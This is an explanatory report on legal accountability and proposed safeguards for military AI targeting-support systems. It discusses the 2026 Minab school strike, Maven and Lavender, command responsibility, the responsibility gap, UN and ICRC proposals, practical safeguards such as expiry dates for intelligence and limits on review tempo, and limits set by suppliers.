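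Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want command responsibility to apply when forces use AI to select targets. The doctrine would work for a general who lets subordinates knowingly attack civilians on a software-generated list. It is less suited to a case where only the software went wrong, because software cannot commit a crime. Convicting a commander is difficult even when subordinates are guilty. *New Court, Same Division*, an article on the doctrine, examines the 2018 acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, by the ICC's appeals judges for crimes his troops had committed. A majority thought the trial judges had misjudged what he could have done about troops fighting in another country.

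The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies. It could convict an engineer of assisting a war crime, but only if the engineer acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. In American civil courts, suppliers can often rely on the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. It protects a contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not. A supplier's test results could therefore be important evidence.

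Contracts also divide responsibility, though users may not know how. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts, the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that users often understand such tools differently from what the contract says, which could explain why some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

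Political accountability can apply even when no one has broken the law. A parliament can ask why a ministry bought a system or dismissed the staff who checked its results, and voters can remove the government. But neither can respond to failures that the government keeps secret.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that when a machine kills the wrong person, nobody may be responsible. Robert Sparrow gave a well-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article about autonomous weapons. It runs roughly as follows:

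1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war unless somebody can fairly be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned that the weapon might choose the wrong target.
3. The commander is not responsible for a choice that the weapon made and that nobody could predict.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nothing would count as punishing it.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

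With decision support, an identifiable person approves each strike, but whether it is fair to blame them for a mistake depends on how much control they had over the decision. If they had a recent photograph, an hour to study it and the authority to refuse, they are responsible for a bad decision in the ordinary way. "Killer Robots" (Sparrow, 2007) argues that a commander cannot fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets. Someone with 20 seconds to review evidence that software chose has hardly more control over a mistake than that commander, so their approval does not make it fair to blame them.

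The premise about programmers is also doubtful, since a general warning that software makes mistakes does not help a user spot one. It is not obvious either that someone must be to blame for every death in war. A bomb can miss its target because of a fault that nobody could have found. It is more troubling when an army could have found the fault but organised the work so that nobody was responsible for looking.

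A common reply to the gap argument is that responsibility is spread among many people, not missing. In a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, officials involved in the Pentagon's Minab inquiry similarly described an accumulation of smaller decisions and several missed chances to prevent the disaster. The reply is convincing about moral responsibility, but each person's share may be too small for a criminal conviction, so there can be a gap in criminal liability even when many people deserve some blame.

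People may also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a failure in a system they only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the human operator in Elish's comparison absorbs the blame and protects the technology. An officer who approves a strike is easy to blame because their name is on the approval, while there is usually no name attached to the software's default settings.

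### One mistaken strike and four people

In a hypothetical case, an army bombs a clinic that used to be an ammunition depot. Two years earlier, an analyst noticed ambulances outside and wrote a note in a separate program, but didn't change the official record because another office maintained it. To save space, an engineer at the software company then set the target screen to show the date of the last review and hide the date of the last photograph.

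When war begins, a senior officer orders a team of ten to approve 600 targets in 12 hours, which gives each member 12 minutes per target. In the last exercise at this pace, 2 per cent of the approved targets were wrong, so the officer can expect about 12 mistakes. One of the ten opens the file on a clinic, which lists it as "ammunition depot, reviewed last month", and approves the strike.

| | What they knew | What they could have done |
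|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Ambulances had been using the building | Pressed the other office to correct the record |
| Engineer | A reviewer could renew a record without a new photograph | Shown both dates, or told the army what the date meant |
| Officer who set the tempo | About one approved target in 50 would be wrong | Added staff, or postponed targets that could not move |
| Person who approved | The record said "depot" and looked recent | Asked for a new photograph, or refused |

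None of them meant to attack a clinic, so Article 30 would probably protect all four. The analyst came closest to the truth but took no part in the decision to attack. The engineer's responsibility depends largely on whether the company had explained the date. The person who approved the attack could have asked for a photograph, but nothing about this file made it look worse than the other 599.

The officer who set the tempo probably deserves the most blame, because that officer knew the process would produce wrong targets and had the power to change it. Yet an investigation that starts from the strike order will first reach the person who approved the strike, and may stop there. The state is responsible in any case, because its forces had both the note about the ambulances and the power to attack, and the fact that these were in different offices is hardly an excuse.

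Small changes to the story would greatly affect who is accountable. If the person who gave approval had dismissed an alert that the last photograph was five years old, they could not claim to have seen no reason for doubt. If the analyst had phoned the officer about the ambulances, the officer would have known about a risk to this particular building as well as the percentage.

### Recklessness and known error rates

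Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, whereas negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. A commander who knows a system's error rate and attacks without further checks is therefore more than negligent. Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

In the *Galić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessly attacking civilians counts as attacking them "wilfully", which satisfied the mental element of the crime. ICC judges have generally applied a stricter standard under Article 30, requiring the accused to have been virtually certain of the result. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) disputes the view that the tribunals' judgments make recklessness sufficient for war crimes in general.

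Suppose a commander knows that one name in ten on a list is a civilian's and orders attacks without checking any of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of attacking at least one civilian in n attacks is

P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance of attacking a civilian in a single attack is 10 per cent. Under the *Galić* approach, a prosecutor could argue that taking this risk was reckless if there was time to check, but it is far below the virtual certainty that the ICC requires. Over 50 attacks, the chance of attacking at least one civilian is 99.5 per cent, so the commander can be virtually certain that this will happen without knowing which target will be the civilian.

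A defence lawyer would reply that every commander expects a long campaign to kill some civilians, and that this is not in itself a crime. But those civilians are normally bystanders in attacks on military targets, whereas in these mistaken attacks the civilian is the target. The prosecutor would still have to show that the commander intended to attack civilians, and judges might not infer this from the commander's near-certainty that a few of the targets would be civilians, without knowing which ones. No international court appears to have ruled on a software error rate.

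Israel's use of the Lavender system may be a real example, if its users knew of the 10 per cent error rate that +972 Magazine reported and attacked without proper checks. The IDF denies that its checks were inadequate. The ICC claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member, but Israel disputes that jurisdiction. To convict a commander, prosecutors would need evidence that the commander knew the error rate, and evidence of how the system's recommendations were checked.

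Knowing that a system has a high error rate does not incriminate a commander who uses it only to decide which files an analyst should open. A commander who never asks for the error rate is a bigger problem for accountability, because not knowing it makes recklessness harder to prove.

Military codes can deal better with accountability for unlawful strikes, since many punish neglect of duty. Joseph Orenstein argues in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* that a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military code is a more realistic route in the Minab case than the Rome Statute, which requires wilfulness.

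Past American cases give little reason to expect trials. In 2015, an American gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for more than an hour and killed 42 people. Military investigators blamed several human and system errors, and the government apologised and offered the families of the dead $6,000, according to ProPublica. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and it punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

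### The UN finding on Minab

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. The UN Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), its three members based their findings on satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and interviews with 73 people. They concluded that the missiles had hit the building that US forces had aimed at.

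The mission called the crime "launching an indiscriminate attack". The Times of Israel's *UN mission* quotes the mission as saying that the failure to update the databases and confirm the building's status "went beyond mere negligence". The mission said US forces had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, and pointed to the murals, signs and playground that anyone could have seen beforehand. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission also inferred recklessness from statements in which President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm.

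The murals are good evidence that US forces failed to verify the target, but they do not show that anyone who approved it had seen them. The missiles' accuracy shows that somebody chose this building, not that they knew it was a school. The leaders' statements suggest a general indifference to civilian harm, but they do not show what the officers responsible knew about this site. CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence would be stronger evidence of recklessness if the warnings covered the school. Calling the crime an indiscriminate attack is also debatable, because that term usually means an attack not aimed at a specific military objective, and these officers apparently thought they were aiming at one.

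Lawyers agree more about whether the Minab school strike violated international law than about whether it was a crime. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) thinks the strike appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects, which Boothby considers binding on all states. But a reply to critics of the war in Just Security argues that a mistake is unlawful only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances, and that establishing this would take more investigation.

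*The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticizes the UN fact-finding mission. Its writer considers the whole war an illegal act of aggression and has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in it, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as loyalty to Washington. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

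The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but says that gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It argues that the failures in Minab were so obvious that it would be difficult to deny that those responsible either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. The general point is sound, but the conclusion about Minab goes beyond the public evidence. Investigators reportedly found that confidence in the building's military label stayed high, and someone confident that a building is military is not consciously risking an attack on a school.

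The mission is not a court, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is much lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. Prosecutors can use the mission's findings, but the United States has not joined the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC could try Americans for a strike in Iran only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case. The Pentagon declined to comment and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

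### The Pentagon's unreleased report

The UN mission said it had received neither answers from the United States nor a full account of the Pentagon's investigation. The investigation began in March, and by September officials were saying the report had been nearly complete for several months, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* repeats CNN's report that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon had meanwhile delayed a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike.

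*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that more than two dozen Democratic senators asked on 13 July for the findings within a week and also wanted a plan to prevent another such mistake. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran. The Straits Times reported the same month that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until at least after the November midterm elections, although the timing was not final.

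Congress has also tried to compel disclosure by law. A provision that Representative Sara Jacobs introduced in the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft contained similar language, and in mid-October negotiators were still working on a joint text. Under the House version, the Pentagon could delay disclosure by continuing to call the investigation unfinished, because the 30 days begin only when it is complete. A fixed date would be harder to avoid. The House provision also would not require the Pentagon to give the report to the public or the victims' families.

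The elections may have more effect than the bill. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and CNN reports that they are preparing extensive investigations into the handling of the Iran war, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *Überlebender Major packt aus*. Committee majorities can subpoena documents and witnesses, which gives them much more power than senators who can only write letters.

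### What records can prove

Outsiders could work out from images and missile fragments that an American missile had hit the school, but a finding of recklessness depends on what people at Central Command believed, which such evidence cannot show.

In the hypothetical clinic case, investigators would first need a copy of the target record as it appeared when the strike was approved. Without one, they could not prove what the approver saw if staff later corrected the database to list the building as a clinic. A log of which files the approver opened, for how long, and which alerts they dismissed would help distinguish a hurried review from approval without review. If a language model was involved, investigators would also need the question, the full answer and the model's version, because asking again may produce a different answer.

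These records are mostly about the person who approved the strike. Even a complete log of that person's 12 minutes at a screen would not show why they had only 12 minutes, so it could strengthen the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. To establish the responsibility of the other three people, investigators would need the analyst's note, the history of the software's settings, the order to approve 600 targets and the results of the earlier exercise. Dorsey and Bo warn that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort accountability as well as oversight.

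A written reason for each approval would show what the person thought they were deciding. Others could check a reason like "recent photograph shows rocket crates", but not one like "target meets criteria". At 12 minutes per target, people would probably start to copy the same sentence into every file, but the repetition would be evidence of how fast they had to work. Central Command could not say whether it had used AI in its 2024 strikes in Iraq, so it seems to lack even simpler records.

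Secrecy can be legitimate, since a full target file could expose an informant, reveal how much detail a satellite can capture or help an enemy fool the software. Companies also want to keep their code from competitors. But the department that classifies the evidence may be the one whose conduct is in question, and it can use secrecy rules to hide its mistakes.

Officials inside government can examine secret evidence if they are independent enough. However, ProPublica reports that the Trump administration fired inspectors general, who investigate their own departments. A former adviser told ProPublica that after a strike like the one in Minab, the civilian-harm staff the Pentagon cut would have helped with an immediate inquiry and public statements.

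Much of what the public needs to know about Minab is not very sensitive. The Pentagon could disclose when an analyst last compared the record with a new photograph, whether an alert appeared and who was responsible for acting on it, without revealing how its satellites work. The senators' July letter asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong.

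## What rules and safeguards are proposed for decision support systems

No treaty deals specifically with military decision support systems. The law of armed conflict governs the attacks they contribute to, but does not specify how well an army must test such software, how old its data may be, or how long a person must spend checking a recommendation. Proposals for filling these gaps range from better screens to a complete halt, and governments have so far agreed on little except further talks. Armed forces could adopt most of the practical safeguards on their own, though few have good evidence behind them.

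### Why existing regimes leave a gap

According to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026), international talks on military AI began about fifteen years ago and until recently dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons. Software that recommends a target and waits for a person's approval falls outside talks on autonomous weapons, which attack without further human intervention. Civilian regulation doesn't cover it either. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes. Joris and colleagues think separate rules for military and civilian AI are hard to justify, since military systems often use the same commercial models as civilian ones, and states have already accepted principles of transparency and oversight for civilian AI.

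Legal review is one possible safeguard, but lawyers disagree about whether decision support systems require it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies AI built into a weapon as a means of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use their weapons as a method. On this reading, Maven needs a review because it matches munitions to targets, even though it cannot fire them itself. The ICRC adds that states should consider reviewing all AI systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice.

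Reviewers could limit legal reviews to software that labels or ranks people and objects as targets, or that estimates civilian harm. A state that resists reviews can argue that software which only informs people harms nobody, any more than a map does, and that armies do not review maps, although a map does not propose whom to attack. The objection is fair against a very broad duty, since a duty to review everything that influences the use of weapons might extend to weather forecasts.

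A review of a decision support system would also have to set conditions for its use. Reviewers can judge a missile by whether it is accurate enough to aim at a military objective, but whether a list of suspects is lawful may depend on whether it is used as leads or as targets. The ICRC wants the review to consider how users behave, including automation bias, and wants a new review whenever a change alters what the system does. This could be a lot of work. Developers built and tested new versions of Maven every 90 days during its early exercises, and replacing its language model would probably require another review. Article 36 would not bind the United States or Israel, because neither has joined the Protocol.

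### What each proposal would require

The ICRC would let armed forces use decision support systems under certain conditions. Its 16 recommendations require users to check the software's output against all other reasonably available information and never to treat it as the sole basis for a legal assessment. The ICRC would also exclude these systems from nuclear command and control and bar armed forces from feeding the systems' target recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

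Several campaign groups want states to stop using AI for targeting before they negotiate rules on it. In March 2026, the British group Article 36 urged governments to stop basing target recommendations on AI until international rules exist (Guyot and Moyes, 2026, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026) goes further, calling for a moratorium on AI for the use of force in general and for companies to stop supplying it.

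| | May forces use AI to recommend targets now? | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| States that oppose new law | Yes | Better training and national policy |
| ICRC | Yes, under conditions | Legal review, realistic testing, checks against other sources |
| Article 36 | No | New rules under which AI is never the primary basis for life-and-death decisions; disclosure of AI functions and harm |
| Human Rights Watch | Not as the basis for targeting decisions | Meaningful human control; predictable, explainable systems; lawfully collected data |
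| Privacy International | No | International rules and effective safeguards, including for personal data |

The differences in wording could greatly affect which uses of AI are prohibited. Article 36's call concerns systems that generate, identify or recommend targets, so an army could still use AI to compare an existing target list with new satellite images. Privacy International's moratorium might prohibit that as well, although such a program could have identified the school in Minab. The Human Rights Watch version prohibits too little, because a commander could keep using a scoring system and maintain that its score was only one input, much as the IDF describe Lavender.

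Guyot and Moyes argue that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits to civilians should not outweigh actual harm. Human Rights Watch adds that armies adopt systems faster than anyone can test them, and that data from one war may not be suitable for testing a system meant for another. Withdrawing a faulty system later does not help the people it has already harmed. These arguments are strong even without proof that AI has increased civilian deaths, because they put the burden of proof on the army that wants to use the software.

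However, a halt might not make strikes more careful. Analysts followed the wrong car in Kabul without AI, and an army that gave up its software could keep the same targets, deadlines and rules of engagement. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify a halt, since they cannot see whether an analyst consulted an AI score. This makes a halt less attractive to a government that distrusts its rivals, although states have accepted many rules on the treatment of prisoners that are also hard to verify.

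Guyot and Moyes also want people to have a right to keep their personal data out of targeting systems. Someone in Gaza could hardly enforce this right against the Israeli army. It would be more useful against companies that hold the data, and Article 36 wants the law to require them to respect it.

Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that states with strong armed forces and advanced AI are cautious about new law or opposed to it. They have a point, because distinction, precautions and proportionality already apply to every attack, and a commander who bombs a house on the basis of an unchecked score already breaks the law. But existing law does not require an army to publish an error rate or to photograph a building again before bombing it. National policy can require both, but a government can drop its policy, as the Pentagon did in 2025 with its programme for reducing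 civilian harm. Training also has limits, since the survey by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more.

States could also agree on what the existing rules mean for AI. Human Rights Watch argues that if an army chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time for checking targets, it cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. Agreeing on this would be important in a campaign as fast as the one against Iran. Commanders would reply that speed has military value, for example in hitting launchers before they fire, which justifies haste for launchers but not for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

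### What states have agreed

The United States once led the effort to set voluntary standards. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which many states endorsed. It has since suspended that work, according to Just Security.

A parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023, has also lost support. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 80 states present signed the recommendations, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe both countries as increasingly detached from the process. The fairly modest recommendations included assessing risks before deployment and documenting decisions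 so that investigators can establish who was responsible. Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, told the summit that requiring a human to trigger a weapon was outdated even for conventional weapons. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

The United Nations has begun to discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The vote was 167 to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States, which had supported a similar text in 2024, voted against the resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It said the resolution risked leading towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

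Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that delegates to the UN exchanges in June 2026 considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. The United States stayed away, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. China supported a new UN process, according to Just Security, but will probably be wary of rules that would limit its own forces. Joris and colleagues, who took part, say that the three-day schedule included only one hour for proposed rules, and that the official debate largely ignored the companies that build the systems.

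The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, then held two votes in October 2026. On 30 October, 171 states supported a new resolution on military AI that provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). In a separate vote, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. During the committee's debates, Pakistan warned that armies were already using AI to identify targets and that a lack of human control could make existing problems worse. The United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

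At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Nearly 100 countries had pressed for binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected (Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026)). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Even a binding treaty in 2028 would probably not cover software like Maven and Lavender, because a human approves the strikes.

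The new dialogue on military AI is therefore the more promising forum for decision support. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might persuade the United States and Russia to take part in a UN process, since each could block anything it disliked. But the same rule has just led to a weak result on autonomous weapons. A majority of states could instead agree on detailed standards without the main users of these systems and hope that some of them would join later.

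### Practical safeguards and the evidence for them

An armed force can improve its own procedures without waiting for a treaty. Each of the following safeguards addresses a particular failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the conditions of use | Software that performs worse in a new place or season | Good for objects, poor for judging who is a fighter |
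| A human judgement before the system's | Accepting wrong advice | Indirect, from experiments |
| Display of uncertainty and contrary evidence | Weak or conflicting reports that look certain | Mixed |
| Expiry dates on intelligence | Old entries that nobody has checked | Cases such as Minab, but no trial |
| Limits on tempo | Approval without review | Cases such as Kabul, but no trial |
| Audit logs | Mistakes that nobody can trace or learn from | They help investigators, but nobody has shown that they prevent mistakes |

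Of the proposed safeguards, testing has the best support, because tests have already exposed serious weaknesses. Maven's algorithms, for example, reportedly recognised tanks much less often in snow. The ICRC wants developers to simulate enemy deception and realistic civilian activity, involve future users in the tests, and tell them which conditions have not been tested. It also wants armed forces to suspend a system when reviews after its use reveal a problem. Tests are much less informative for software that identifies fighters, because testers often do not know which people really are fighters.

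A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the software's advice can compare the two. Participants in the West Point experiment did this, and the cadets seldom followed wrong advice. But nobody in the experiment saw the advice first, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the order helped. Researchers could test this by showing the advice first to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

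An army could test a system that scores people by giving an analyst some high-scoring files mixed with files on people chosen at random, with all scores removed. If the analyst could not tell them apart, the files would contain little that a human could recognise as evidence, and the army would be relying almost entirely on the score. Checking every target this way would take too long, but a weekly sample would be enough to reveal the problem.

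The ICRC also wants screens to show how old the data are and how the software weighs them, and to let users challenge the result. But Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. It would therefore be more useful to list the facts that count against the recommendation, such as that the man shares his phone with his brother and works for a bakery.

Expiry dates would deal with intelligence that was right when somebody recorded it. If r is the chance that a target changes in a given period, and e is the largest acceptable chance that an entry is out of date, the entry should expire after

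t = ln(1 − e) / ln(1 − r)

periods. Suppose 2 per cent of military buildings turn civilian each year and the army accepts a 1 per cent chance of error. A building's entry should then expire after about six months. A mobile launcher with a 10 per cent chance of moving each hour would need a new sighting after about six minutes. In practice r is uncertain and probably higher near a town that is growing, and choosing e is a moral and legal decision.

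The time limit on a target entry must run from when someone last looked at the building, not from the last review of its file, because reviewers kept revalidating the school in Minab as a military site. The software should also remove expired entries from the strike list rather than just display a warning, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the school was struck. With a six-month limit, a target bank of 10,000 buildings would need about 55 new checks a day, and an army that can't manage that could keep a smaller bank.

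The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down at certain points to allow time for thought. An army could apply this by setting a minimum review time for fixed targets. If 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift and spent half an hour on each target, they could approve at most 480 targets a day. That would have been enough for the Iran war's average of about 340 a day, but the first day's 1,000 or more targets would have required more than twice as many reviewers. A minimum time would not ensure that reviewers pay attention, and troops under fire would need an exception, but commanders who wanted more targets would have to add reviewers.

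Audit logs do little to prevent the first mistake, but an army needs them to find out whether any of its other safeguards work. US Central Command seems to lack even a simple record of which software was used in which strikes, and keeping one would be an improvement.

### Limits set by suppliers

Companies make some of these choices before an army uses the system. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, point out that suppliers help choose the training data and the threshold at which the software classifies something as a target. A supplier can also restrict what its customers do with the product, as Anthropic tried to do in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

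Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and prepared to replace it. Anthropic's limits would still have allowed Claude to help select targets as long as a human approved each strike. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces in the Iran war relied on Maven, with Claude integrated, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon has a similar gap. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's national security chief arguing that keeping the models in the cloud prevents anyone from building them directly into weapons. But a headquarters with a network connection could ask a cloud model to rank targets.

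Companies have good reasons to set limits. They know their models' weaknesses better than most customers do, and they can write restrictions into contracts now, while states may still be negotiating in 2028. Joris and colleagues add that under the UN's guiding principles on business, companies are themselves responsible for respecting human rights, whatever their customers are willing to do. Being careful is also in companies' own interest. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a technology company's infrastructure can become a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage.

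The main argument against such limits is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. Companies may also be poorly qualified to decide this. Bruun and Goussac found few references to the law of armed conflict on the websites and recruitment pages of several suppliers, including Anthropic and Palantir. An army can also turn to a competitor. According to CIGI, the dispute boosted start-ups that want to put language models directly into weapons. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have affected the Pentagon's choice of suppliers more than its actions.

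Suppliers could probably do more good by disclosing what their products cannot do. Bruun and Goussac recommend that states test suppliers' claims independently and require suppliers by contract to disclose legally relevant information. Some Central Command staff reportedly believed that Maven would flag old intelligence. A contract requiring Palantir to tell every user which checks the software performs might have corrected this belief.
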